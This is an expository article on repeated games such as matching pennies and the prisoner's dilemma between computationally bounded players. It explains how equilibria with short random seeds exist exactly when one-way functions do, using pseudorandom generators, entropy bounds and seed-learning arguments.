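# One-Way Functions and Cooperation Between Computationally Bounded Agents in Repeated Games

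## Repeated games, equilibrium and one-way functions

In a repeated game, the same players play a game many times, and each sees what the others did last time before choosing again. A player who would cheat in a single encounter may cooperate if the others can retaliate later. The classical theory assumes that players reason perfectly and have unlimited random numbers. Herbert Simon questioned the assumption of perfect reasoning in the 1950s, and later researchers, borrowing from computer science, have asked what happens when players have limited computing time and limited randomness.

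Limits on computing power handicap players, but they also make secrets possible. A player can safely follow a fixed rule if an opponent would need centuries to work it out. The simplest way to get this safety is to use a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2018) proved that in this very small game, fast players with few random bits can reach a nearly stable way of playing if and only if one-way functions exist.

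### Two stage games

The stage game is the single game that the players repeat. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin at the same moment, showing heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Each cell below gives Player 1's payoff first.

| Matching pennies | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
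|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

There is nothing here for the two to cooperate about. In the prisoner's dilemma there is:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

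### Repetition and equilibrium

A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that specifies how a player acts after every possible history of play. The strategy is pure if the rule picks a single action after each history, but the rule may instead give the probability of choosing each action.

Players may repeat the stage game a fixed number of times, n, and then their payoff is the average over the n rounds. Or they may go on forever and discount the future. Write d, a number between 0 and 1, for the discount factor: the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A player who receives u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on then has a total payoff of

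(1 − d)(u₀ + d·u₁ + d²·u₂ + …).

The factor 1 − d in front keeps the total on the scale of the stage game, so a payoff of 3 in every round gives a total of 3. Discounting makes the infinite game nearly a finite one. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, show that ignoring everything after round k/(1 − d) changes a player's payoff by at most the largest stage payoff divided by eᵏ. At d = 0.99, the rounds of the prisoner's dilemma after the thousandth are together worth less than 0.0002.

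A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. In matching pennies, it is for both to flip a fair coin, because an opponent can exploit any bias. For example, if Player 1 shows heads with probability p greater than 1/2, Player 2 can show tails every time and win 2p − 1 on average. Over n rounds, the only exact equilibrium is for each player to make n independent fair flips. This requires n random bits per player, so players with fewer bits cannot play it.

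An ε-equilibrium relaxes the requirement by letting each player gain up to ε from switching alone. Suppose Player 1 shows heads 60 percent of the time and Player 2 flips a fair coin. Player 1 cannot gain by switching, because every strategy has the same expected payoff against a fair coin, while Player 2 could gain 0.2 by always showing tails. The pair of strategies is therefore a 0.2-equilibrium.

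### Punishment and the folk theorem

The threat of punishment usually sustains cooperation in a repeated game, and its strength depends on how far the others can lower a player's payoff. A player's punishment level, usually called the minmax, is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. This level depends on how the punishers may randomize. For the pure punishment level, each must choose a definite action. For the mixed level, each may randomize independently, and for the correlated level, they may randomize jointly, using coin flips the punished player cannot see.

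In matching pennies, if Player 2 must choose heads or tails without randomizing, Player 1 can win by matching that choice, so Player 1's pure punishment level is 1. Player 2 can hold Player 1 to an expected payoff of 0 by flipping a fair coin, so the mixed punishment level is 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, the punisher defects and the best reply is also to defect, so the punishment level is 1 whatever randomization the punisher is allowed.

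The mixed and correlated levels can differ only when there are at least three players, because a lone punisher has nobody to coordinate with. Suppose A and B want to punish C, and each of the three picks heads or tails. C gets 0 if A and B pick the same side and C picks the other, and gets 1 otherwise. If A and B must commit to definite actions, C can always get 1. If they flip separate fair coins, C gets 0 a quarter of the time and averages 3/4, and no other pair of separate coins gives C a lower average. If they can flip one coin together in secret, they always agree, C guesses wrong half the time, and the average drops to 1/2.

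The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. As Halpern and colleagues state it informally, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with any payoffs that the players could reach by some coordinated mixture of the stage game's outcomes and that give every player more than their punishment level. With discounting, the players must also be patient enough, meaning that d must be close enough to 1. In the proof, the players follow an agreed sequence of actions, and if anyone departs from it, the others push that player down to the punishment level. A strategy that cooperates until someone deviates and then punishes is called a trigger strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent cooperation meets the payoff condition because it gives each player 3, which is more than the punishment level of 1. Taking turns at being the lone defector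 also meets it, with about 2 for each player.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known last round prevents cooperation. Nobody can be punished after round n, so both players defect in it. Defection in round n − 1 then can't change what happens in round n, so both players defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, prove a general version. If every equilibrium of the stage game gives each player exactly the mixed punishment level, then in any equilibrium of the n-round game the players play a stage-game equilibrium in every round they actually reach. Both matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma meet that condition. A folk theorem for finitely repeated games holds when, for every player, the stage game has some equilibrium that gives that player more than the punishment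 level, because every player then has something to lose in the closing rounds.

Cooperation is also possible in equilibrium if the definition allows small gains from deviating. If both players in an n-round prisoner's dilemma use a trigger strategy, the best deviation is to defect only in the last round, which gains 1 in total, or 1/n per round on average. The pair of trigger strategies is therefore a 1/n-equilibrium.

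A well-known weakness of Nash equilibrium is that it lets players rely on threats they would not want to carry out, since punishing often lowers the punisher's own payoff too. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which a player has already deviated.

### Players with limited time

A polynomial-time player is one whose strategy takes at most nᵏ steps for some fixed k, where n measures the size of the task, such as the number of rounds in repeated matching pennies. The definition would be empty for a single game of fixed size, as Halpern and colleagues point out, so the theory uses infinite sequences of games, one for each n. Budinich and Fortnow, like Hubáček and colleagues, model a player as a family of Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates), with one circuit for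 each n and a number of gates polynomial in n. This model allows slightly more than an ordinary program does, because the circuit's design may change with n, and it covers everything that a fast program can decide, with or without coin flips.

In the model of Hubáček and colleagues, each player draws a string of truly random bits once, before play begins. If the string is short, it is called a seed. In every round, the player's circuit computes the next action from this string and the history so far.

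The theory also needs a definition of quantities too small to matter. A function of n is negligible if, for every c, it eventually stays below 1/nᶜ, as 2⁻ⁿ does. It is noticeable if, for some c, it eventually stays above 1/nᶜ, as 1/n does. This threshold suits polynomial-time players because polynomially many attempts turn a noticeable chance of success into near-certainty but leave a negligible chance negligible.

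A computational equilibrium, a notion that Hubáček and colleagues take from earlier work by Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, is an ε-equilibrium with negligible ε in which strategies and deviations must all run in polynomial time. Let Cᵢ be player i's strategy, C₋ᵢ the strategies of the others, and u player i's average payoff over the n rounds. Then for every polynomial-time alternative C′ᵢ there must be a negligible ε such that, for all large enough n,

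E[u(Cᵢ, C₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[u(C′ᵢ, C₋ᵢ)] − ε(n).

(The formula in Hubáček and colleagues has a plus sign in front of ε. That is a slip, since "deviating" to the very same strategy would then break the condition; their wording makes the intended meaning clear.)

The tolerance is needed because such players can't be expected to reach an exact equilibrium. An opponent who guesses a seed of s bits at random is right with probability 2⁻ˢ and can then win every round of matching pennies, so the expected gain is negligible but greater than zero. The limit on deviations matters even more, because an opponent with unlimited time could try every seed and keep those that fit the moves so far, and no cryptography would protect against that. The standard is still demanding. Cooperation in the n-round prisoner's dilemma fails it because a player can gain 1/n by defecting in the last round, which is a noticeable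 amount.

### One-way functions

A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but every polynomial-time algorithm that receives f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to the same value. Multiplying two large primes is the textbook candidate, since the product takes a moment and nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from it. The word "random" carries weight in the definition. A problem that is hard only in rare cases would be no use for hiding a seed. (A function might also be hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths and easy at others. Hubáček and colleagues call that an almost one-way function, and some of their results need the distinction.)

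Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes their existence as a long-standing open conjecture, because a proof would imply that P differs from NP. The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly find a solution whenever it can quickly check one. A computer can quickly check that f(x) = y, so if P equalled NP, it could also quickly find such an x, and no function would be one-way. Nobody knows how to prove that P ≠ NP implies one-way functions exist. P ≠ NP would guarantee only that some instances of some problems are hard, whereas a one-way function must be hard to invert on random inputs.

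Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, including Fortnow, who co-authored the matching-pennies theorem. He wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he knows of no good approach to a proof and does not expect to see one in his lifetime. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson afterwards put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

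Hardness assumptions sometimes fail. OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about the satisfiability of logical formulas from which researchers had derived many other hardness results. But according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm that refuted it still takes time of roughly 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), far more than any polynomial, so one-way functions may still exist. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that AI has not publicly broken any widely used encryption. They also quote Aaronson as "virtually certain" that the laboratories are withholding cryptographic results.

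### Pseudorandomness

A pseudorandom generator is a polynomial-time algorithm that stretches a seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from truly random bits. More exactly, any such test accepts generated strings and random strings with probabilities that differ only negligibly. This must hold even when the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of the strings of a given length. With a 1,000-bit seed, for example, a generator can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of a million bits.

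The property needed in a game sounds weaker than pseudorandomness. An opponent who has seen the moves so far must not be able to guess the next one. A predictor is an algorithm that makes such guesses, and a sequence is unpredictable if every polynomial-time predictor is right with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that an algorithm that stretches a seed is a pseudorandom generator exactly when its output is unpredictable.

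A predictor that guesses the next bit noticeably better than chance is already a test, because on truly random bits it would be right only half the time. Conversely, suppose some test accepts generated strings more often than random ones by a noticeable margin m. If we start from a random string and replace its n bits with generated ones, one at a time from the left, the chance of acceptance rises by m in total, so the replacement at some position i raises it by at least m/n. A predictor for bit i takes the first i − 1 generated bits, adds a random guess for bit i and random bits for the rest, and runs the test. It keeps the guess if the test accepts and flips it otherwise. The result is right with probability at least 1/2 + m/n, which is noticeably better than chance.

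Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved in 1999 that pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do. If they exist, the seed for n rounds can be as short as nᵃ bits for any a greater than 0. With a = 1/2, for example, a thousand-bit seed is enough for a million rounds. A generator that stretches its seed far enough is a one-way function, because anyone who could recover seeds from its outputs could also tell those outputs from truly random strings, hardly any of which have a seed.

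The converse was much harder to prove, but a special case shows the idea. Let f be a one-way function that permutes the strings of some fixed length, so that every string has exactly one preimage. The seed consists of two strings of that length, x and y. The generator applies f to x repeatedly and after each application records one bit, the parity of the current string at the positions where y has a 1. It then outputs these bits in reverse order. Budinich and Fortnow use this generator for one of their theorems. Because of the reversal, each new bit comes from the preimage of the string that gave the previous bit. An opponent who could guess the new bit from those already output noticeably better than chance could therefore invert f. Håstad and colleagues showed how to construct a generator without assuming that f is a permutation.

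A pseudorandom function extends the idea to a table too big to write down. It is a family of functions fₛ, one for each seed s, that are all quick to compute. An opponent who does not know s can ask for the value at any input and still cannot tell fₛ from a function whose values were each chosen by fresh coin flips. Players who share s can get their common random number for round t by computing fₛ(t), without working through the earlier rounds. Pseudorandom functions also exist if one-way functions do.

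The right players must also receive s through messages that everyone else can see. Public-key encryption makes it possible to send them s secretly, even if the parties share no secret beforehand. Each player generates a pair of keys, announces the public key and keeps the secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can read it. The scheme is secure if a polynomial-time opponent who picks two messages and receives the encryption of one of them can identify which one was encrypted with at most a negligible advantage over random guessing.

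Public-key encryption is a stronger assumption than one-way functions. Halpern and colleagues note that it implies pseudorandom functions, and it therefore implies one-way functions, but nobody knows how to construct it from an arbitrary one-way function. *Quantum One-Way Functions and Related Cryptographic Primitives* (2026) lists what one-way functions are enough to build, including encryption between parties who already share a key, commitments and digital signatures. The list does not include public-key encryption.

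Playing matching pennies well means being unpredictable, so it is unsurprising that a theorem about its equilibrium depends on pseudorandomness. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two cooperating players are completely predictable, and the threat of an unrandomized action keeps them cooperating. Budinich and Fortnow left open whether their results extend to games that are not zero-sum, which raises the question of whether the condition that decides equilibrium in matching pennies also decides cooperation.

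## Why a player with too few random bits can be exploited

Suppose for now that both players can compute anything instantly and are limited only in their random bits. In n rounds of matching pennies, a player with n bits can flip a fair coin every time, and no opponent can do better than break even. Budinich and Fortnow showed that if Player 2 has only n(1 − γ) bits, where γ is the missing fraction, Player 1 has a strategy that wins at least γ per round on average. If Player 2 has 900 bits for 1,000 rounds, for example, Player 1 can win an average of at least 0.1 points per round, or 100 in total, one for each missing bit.

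Player 1 is assumed here to know Player 2's strategy, but not the values of the random bits. This assumption is justified because in an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching strategies, even to one chosen with full knowledge of the other player's strategy.

### Playing against the majority

Player 2's random bits can form 2^(n(1 − γ)) different strings, and each string determines what Player 2 does after every history. Player 1 starts with a list of all the strings. Before each round, Player 1 counts how many strings on the list lead to heads and how many to tails, and plays whichever side has more. After seeing Player 2's move, Player 1 crosses out every string that would have led to the other move.

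Suppose there are four rounds and two random bits, so that γ = 1/2, and the bits select one of the sequences HHTT, HTHT, THTH and TTHH. Two of these begin with heads and two with tails, so Player 1 can only guess in the first round and earns 0 on average. The two sequences still possible differ in the second round, so Player 1 has to guess again. After that round only one sequence remains, and Player 1 is certain to win the last two rounds. Player 1's expected total is 2, an average of 1/2 per round.

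In every sequence, Player 2's third move is the opposite of the second, and the fourth is the opposite of the first. Counting heads would not have revealed this pattern, because every sequence contains two heads and two tails, and exactly half of the sequences show heads in each round.

The general proof adds up what Player 1 has won and what Player 1 has learned. Let Sₜ be the set of strings still on the list before round t, and define

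φ(t) = (Player 1's winnings before round t) − log₂|Sₜ|.

The logarithm is the number of bits that Player 1 still doesn't know, so φ starts at −n(1 − γ). Let p be the majority's share of the list, which is somewhere between 1/2 and 1. Player 1 wins the round with probability p and loses it with probability 1 − p, for an expected gain of 2p − 1. After a win the list shrinks to a fraction p of its length, and after a loss to a fraction 1 − p. Its logarithm therefore falls on average by

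H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is the entropy of a coin that lands on one side with probability p, a measure of how uncertain the flip is. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands the same way. So in each round φ rises on average by 2p − 1 + H(p), and the whole proof rests on the inequality

2p − 1 + H(p) ≥ 1 for 1/2 ≤ p ≤ 1.

The sum of Player 1's winnings and the bits learned is 1 both at p = 1/2, where Player 1 earns nothing but learns a full bit, and at p = 1, where Player 1 wins a point but learns nothing. In between, the sum is greater than 1 because, as Hubáček and colleagues argue, the graph of H is concave and so lies above the line 2 − 2p that joins its endpoints. After n rounds φ has risen by at least n on average, to at least nγ. Since the logarithm of the list's length is never negative, Player 1's winnings are at least φ, and the average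 per round is at least γ.

In the four-round example p is always 1/2 or 1, so φ rises by exactly 1 each time:

| | Sequences left | Player 1's expected winnings | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| After round 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Player 2 could have used the same two bits less well, by choosing among HHHH, THHH, HTHH and HHTH. These sequences split unevenly between heads and tails in the early rounds, so Player 1 earns 5/8 per round instead of 1/2.

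Player 2 cannot keep the loss below γ per round. In *On Finite Strategy Sets for Finitely Repeated Zero-Sum Games*, O'Connell and Stearns (2003) calculated the exact value of a repeated game with two actions per player when one player may randomize over only K fixed strategies and the opponent is unrestricted. For matching pennies with K equal to 2 to the power n(1 − γ), their formula gives the restricted player exactly −γ. They also show that this player can play optimally by randomizing at the start, playing a fixed action once the bits run out, and ignoring the opponent's moves throughout, so saving bits for later has no benefit.

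### The approximate equilibria that remain

If either player has fewer than n random bits, matching pennies has no exact equilibrium. Suppose Player 1 lacks a fraction γ₁ of the n bits and Player 2 lacks a fraction γ₂. In equilibrium, Player 1 must get at least γ₂, because the majority strategy would earn that much, and Player 2 must likewise get at least γ₁. If either fraction were positive, the two payoffs would add up to more than 0, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

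Budinich and Fortnow prove that when both players have the same number of random bits, a γ-equilibrium exists exactly when each has at least n(1 − γ). In one such equilibrium, both players flip fair coins for the first n(1 − γ) rounds. Player 1 then always plays heads while Player 2 alternates between heads and tails, so each wins half of the remaining rounds and both have an average payoff of 0. Either player could switch strategies and win all of the last γn rounds, but that would raise their average payoff by only γ. With fewer bits, each player could get an average of more than γ by switching, so a γ-equilibrium would require both to be getting more than 0 already, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

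When the players have different numbers of random bits, the same reasoning limits only the sum of their shortages. In an ε-equilibrium, Player 1 must get at least γ₂ − ε and Player 2 at least γ₁ − ε, so γ₁ + γ₂ can be at most 2ε. One player can therefore have fewer than n(1 − ε) bits. For example, suppose the game lasts ten rounds, and Player 1 has nine bits while Player 2 has seven. Both flip coins for seven rounds. In the last three, Player 2 always plays heads, while Player 1 plays heads once and flips a coin twice. Player 1 averages 0.1 and could get 0.3 by playing heads in all three. Player 2 averages −0.1 and could get 0.1 by playing tails against Player 1's one predictable move. Each could gain 0.2, so this is a 0.2-equilibrium, even though Player 2 has one bit fewer than the eight required by the theorem for equal supplies.

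In an infinite game with discounting, players need only a finite number of random bits for an approximate equilibrium, because payoffs in the distant future add little to the total. Budinich and Fortnow use the same pair of strategies for this game, with coin flips for n rounds and fixed play afterwards. If the discount factor is d and total payoffs are put on the scale of the stage game, a player who wins every round after round n gains at most dⁿ from those rounds. At d = 0.99, 459 bits per player are enough for a 0.01-equilibrium.

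### From coin flips to entropy

Players can randomize without fair coins, and other zero-sum games call for other mixtures. In rock-paper-scissors, each of the three actions must have probability 1/3. Entropy measures the randomness of all these choices on one scale. For a random choice with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, or about 1.58 bits for a round of rock-paper-scissors. Hubáček and colleagues also proved the result about the majority strategy for an opponent whose strategy has entropy n(1 − γ), however the opponent produces it.

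The result was already implicit in the work of Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada. Their paper *Strategic Entropy and Complexity in Repeated Games* (1999) introduced the strategic entropy of a strategy, which is the largest entropy that an opponent can induce in the sequence of play. They were originally interested in players with little memory, whom they modelled as automata with m internal states. Such automata can carry out only a limited number of strategies, so a player who randomizes over them has a strategic entropy of at most a constant times m·log m. If that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the player can in the long run guarantee no more than a player who never randomizes, which in matching pennies means losing almost every round.

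Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, then found what a player can guarantee with a given amount of entropy. Let U(h) be the highest payoff that the player can guarantee in a single round with a mixture of entropy at most h. A player with h bits per round can sometimes guarantee more than U(h) per round by using the entropy unevenly. With half a bit per round of matching pennies, a player could use a coin that lands heads 89 percent of the time, which has an entropy of about 0.5. An opponent who exploits the bias would then win 0.78 per round from the player. If the player instead flips a fair coin in half of the rounds and plays a fixed move in the others, the loss is at most 0.5 per round on average. In general, the best guarantee is cav U(h), up to an error that shrinks like 1/n, where cav U is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below U. For matching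 pennies, cav U(h) = h − 1, which at h = 1 − γ gives −γ again.

No strategy can guarantee more than cav U(h), because in each round the opponent can choose the best reply to the probabilities of the player's next move, given the history. If that move has entropy x, the player gets at most U(x), and so at most cav U(x). Since cav U is concave, its average over the rounds is at most its value at the average entropy, which is h. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) extends this kind of analysis to players who must take all their randomness from a given random source. It uses methods for extracting good random bits from imperfect ones.

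With more than two actions, a player may benefit from playing one round suboptimally to save randomness for later. O'Connell and Stearns give a two-round example in which the restricted player may randomize over only three sequences of actions. The player's three actions yield 0 or 9, 6 or 5, and 5 or 6, depending on the opponent's choice. The best mixture for a single round is an even one of the second and third actions, which guarantees an expected 5.5. If the player uses it in the first round, they can randomize again after only one of those two actions, and the expected total is 10.75. If the player instead chooses the first action with probability 1/10 and the second with probability 9/10, the first round guarantees only 5.4, but the player can randomize again whenever the second action is chosen, and the expected total rises to 10.85.

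Hubáček and colleagues used these ideas to show that every two-player zero-sum game that requires randomization behaves like matching pennies. Let v be the value of the stage game, which is what Player 1 gets when both play optimally, and let β be the lowest entropy with which Player 2 can play optimally. If Player 2's entropy is only (1 − ε)βn over n rounds, Player 1 has a deterministic strategy that averages at least v + c, where c > 0 depends on the game and ε but not on n.

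Suppose that Player 2 has ½βn bits of entropy, half of what is needed. Along any history, the next move has entropy of at most ¾β in at least a third of the rounds, since otherwise the total would exceed ½βn. In those rounds, Player 1's best reply earns more than v by some fixed amount. If it earned only v, Player 2 would be playing optimally with less entropy than β, which contradicts the definition of β. In the other rounds, Player 1 can get at least v.

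### A game in which predictability is no use to the opponent

For exact equilibria, the need for randomness extends to games that are not zero-sum and to any number of players. When no stage-game equilibrium gives any player more than the mixed punishment level, the players must play a stage-game equilibrium in every round, by the theorem of Hubáček and colleagues on finitely repeated games. If player i needs at least βᵢ bits of entropy for every stage-game equilibrium, then player i needs at least nβᵢ bits over n rounds.

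Their example adds two actions for each player to matching pennies:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: up | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: heads | 0, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Player 1: tails | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Player 1: down | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In every equilibrium of this stage game, both players get 0, which is also their punishment level, and each needs at least one random bit. In an equilibrium of the n-round game, each player therefore needs at least n random bits, as in matching pennies.

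Suppose that Player 2 has no random bits and always plays left. Player 1 can predict every move but gets a payoff of 0 with any reply. Player 2 has a reason to switch, since left usually gives Player 2 −1 and right always gives 0, but that reason is unrelated to exploitation. In a zero-sum game, one player's bad play always benefits the other, so a shortage of randomness that rules out equilibrium also lets the opponent gain. In other games, predictability is dangerous only if the opponent can profit from the prediction, as may happen when a player has to punish somebody with unpredictable moves.

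Many repeated games that are not zero-sum need hardly any randomness. Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria*, report a result by Arthaud that every repeated game either has an equilibrium in which the entropy the players need stays below a fixed bound however long the game lasts, or needs at least one player in every equilibrium to have an amount of entropy that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

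### The cost of computing the majority

A real Player 1 would not have time to check the whole list. If Player 2 has 100 random bits, the list has about 10³⁰ entries, and a machine checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to go through it.

Even with a cleverer method of counting, Player 1 probably couldn't count the strings fast enough. Suppose that Player 2 reads the random bits as true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula, and shows heads in the first round exactly when the formula is true. To compute the share of strings that lead to heads, Player 1 must count the assignments that make the formula true. This problem, called #SAT, is as hard as any in the class #P, which contains the problems of counting solutions that a computer can quickly check. Budinich and Fortnow point out that the majority strategy therefore requires solving #P-hard problems.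 A fast algorithm for #SAT could also be used to tell whether a formula has any solution, which would prove that P = NP.

Player 2 may still be exploitable, because this shows only that one particular strategy is too slow against some opponents. Player 1 just needs some fast strategy that works against the opponent it faces. In the four-round example, Player 1 only had to notice that the third move is always the opposite of the second. A fast player can be sure of finding such a regularity in every opponent with a short seed only if one-way functions don't exist.

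## Short seeds, pseudorandom play and the equivalence with one-way functions

The existence of one-way functions also determines whether polynomial-time players with short seeds can be in equilibrium. Budinich and Fortnow proved this for n rounds of matching pennies between two such players: one-way functions exist if and only if, for every a greater than 0, the game has a computational equilibrium in which neither player uses more than nᵃ truly random bits.

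With a = 1/10, a game 1,024 times as long needs a seed only twice as long. The equilibrium is computational, so a player who switches to another fast strategy can gain at most a negligible amount. In Budinich and Fortnow's model, a player's circuit turns the seed into a fixed sequence of n moves that doesn't depend on what the opponent does. The strategy a player switches to can depend on the opponent's moves.

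Seeds cannot be much shorter than this. A seed of 10·log₂ n bits has only n¹⁰ possible values, so a polynomial-time opponent could try them all and use the majority strategy.

### Pseudorandom play is stable

Suppose first that one-way functions exist. Then there is a pseudorandom generator that stretches nᵃ bits into n, and both players can play its output, reading 0 as heads and 1 as tails. They can use the same generator and make it public, as long as they draw their seeds independently and keep them secret.

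If Player 1 has a polynomial-time strategy S that wins more than 1/nᵏ per round on average against Player 2's generator, then S must win more than 1/nᵏ on average in at least one round i. This gives a test that distinguishes generated strings from random ones. The test runs S against an n-bit string, revealing one bit after each round, and accepts the string if S wins round i. If the bits are truly random, S wins that round with probability exactly 1/2. If they come from the generator, S wins it with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/(2nᵏ). The two probabilities differ by a noticeable amount, which is impossible if the generator is pseudorandom.

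For example, if S won 0.01 per round on average over 1,000 rounds, it would win at least one of those rounds with a probability of 50.5 percent or more. The test would then accept at least 50.5 percent of generated strings but only 50 percent of random ones, and a few tens of thousands of trials would be enough to detect the difference.

By the same argument, using a test that accepts when S loses, S cannot do noticeably worse than break even. So any polynomial-time strategy, including the other player's generator, has an expected payoff within 1/nᵏ⁺¹ of 0 against the generator, for every k and all large enough n. Switching can therefore gain at most 2/nᵏ⁺¹, which is no more than 1/nᵏ once n is at least 2.

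The test runs S as one of its steps, so the test is fast only if S is fast. The proof uses the limit on deviations here. The generator also protects a player against every fast opponent, even one that is not playing an equilibrium strategy. Since either player could switch to a generator, both players' payoffs must be within a negligible amount of 0 in every computational equilibrium.

### One predictable round is enough

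For the other half of the theorem, suppose that one-way functions do not exist. Then pseudorandom generators do not exist either, so some test can distinguish Player 2's moves from coin flips, and by Yao's theorem some predictor can guess them better than chance. Budinich and Fortnow's printed proof assumes that this predictor is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ in every round, for some constant δ > 0. Player 1 could then use its predictions to win at least 2δ per round.

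Yao's theorem does not provide such a predictor. Player 2 can use the nᵃ bits of the seed as the first nᵃ moves, which are unpredictable. With n − 1 random bits, Player 2 could flip a fair coin in every round but the last and then repeat the first move, so only the last round would be predictable. The predictor's advantage may also shrink as n grows. If a test accepts Player 2's sequences more often than random ones by a margin m, Yao's argument gives a predictor that is right with probability at least 1/2 + m/n in some round, and m itself may shrink with n.

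The proof is easy to repair. Player 1 uses the predictor in round i and flips a fair coin in all the others. Player 1 breaks even on the coin flips against any opponent and gains at least 2m/n from the prediction, so the average gain is at least 2m/n² per round. This is tiny, but it is noticeable if m is, and a computational equilibrium allows only negligible gains.

Hubáček and colleagues published a similar proof that also covers opponents who react to the history. They consider the full record of an n-round game in which Player 1 flips a fair coin in every round. The record is 2n bits long, but if Player 2 uses at most n − 1 random bits, producing it takes at most 2n − 1 random bits. The procedure that produces the record therefore stretches its random input by at least one bit. Without one-way functions, its output cannot be pseudorandom, so some bit of the record is predictable. That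 bit must be one of Player 2's moves, because Player 1's moves are fresh coin flips.

Player 1 flips coins until that round, plays the predicted move, and then returns to flipping coins. The earlier coin flips avoid losses and also produce the kind of record on which the predictor works, one in which Player 1 has moved at random. The predictor might fail if Player 1 had played differently.

Player 1 does not need n random bits for this. The expected payoff is an average over all possible sequences of flips, so at least one sequence gives at least the average payoff, and Player 1's circuit can have that sequence built in.

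The last step is to show that one of the players can gain a noticeable amount by switching strategies. Let g be the average that Player 1 can win with the predictor. If Player 1 gets at most g/2 in the supposed equilibrium, switching to the predictor gains at least g/2. If Player 1 gets more than g/2, then Player 2 is losing more than g/2 and can break even by flipping coins.

This version of the proof is stronger than the theorem requires, because only one player has to be short of randomness, and only by one bit. There is consequently nothing in between the two cases. If one-way functions exist, nᵃ bits are enough for every a greater than 0, and if they don't, each player needs all n. (The players here are circuits, so strictly speaking the argument yields a one-way function that small circuits can compute, which need not be a single fast program.)

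### Learning the seed in other zero-sum games

Hubáček and colleagues extended the second half of the theorem to other two-player zero-sum games by having Player 1 learn Player 2's seed. They took the method from *Learning to Impersonate* (Naor and Rothblum, 2006), which studies a problem in authentication. Alice and Bob share a secret that lets Alice recognise Bob's messages. Eve knows their algorithms but not the secret, and she wants to watch until she can imitate Bob's next message well enough to fool Alice. In the repeated game, Player 2's seed is the secret and the history of play is what Eve observes.

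Eve cannot fix in advance how many rounds to watch, because Bob might send uninformative messages for a long time before he starts using the secret. Naor and Rothblum's learner therefore decides in each round whether to stop, by considering all the secrets that fit the messages so far. If nearly all of them lead to nearly the same prediction, it picks one and predicts accordingly. Otherwise it waits for the next message, which will be informative because these secrets lead to different predictions about it. The same trade-off faced Player 1 in the majority strategy, who either won or gained information in each round.

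Suppose that Player 2 has a short seed of 100 bits in matching pennies. If fewer than 90 percent of the seeds that fit the history agree on the next move, that move has an entropy of at least 0.469 bits. The whole game cannot reveal more than 100 bits about the seed, so this can happen in at most about 213 rounds on average. In a game of 1,000 rounds, Player 1 could predict Player 2's move with at least 90 percent confidence in the other 787 or so.

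In the general case, Bob may also flip new coins during play, so each secret determines a probability distribution over messages rather than a definite message. Naor and Rothblum require the learner's distribution to be within ε of the true one, except with probability δ. They measure distance by the largest difference in the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. Until the learner can stop, each message lowers the entropy of the secret by at least ε²δ/32 on average. If the secret has L bits, the learner needs at most a constant times L/(δ²ε²) rounds. They also show that some processes require at least on the order of 1/δ + L/ε rounds, whatever the learner's computing power.

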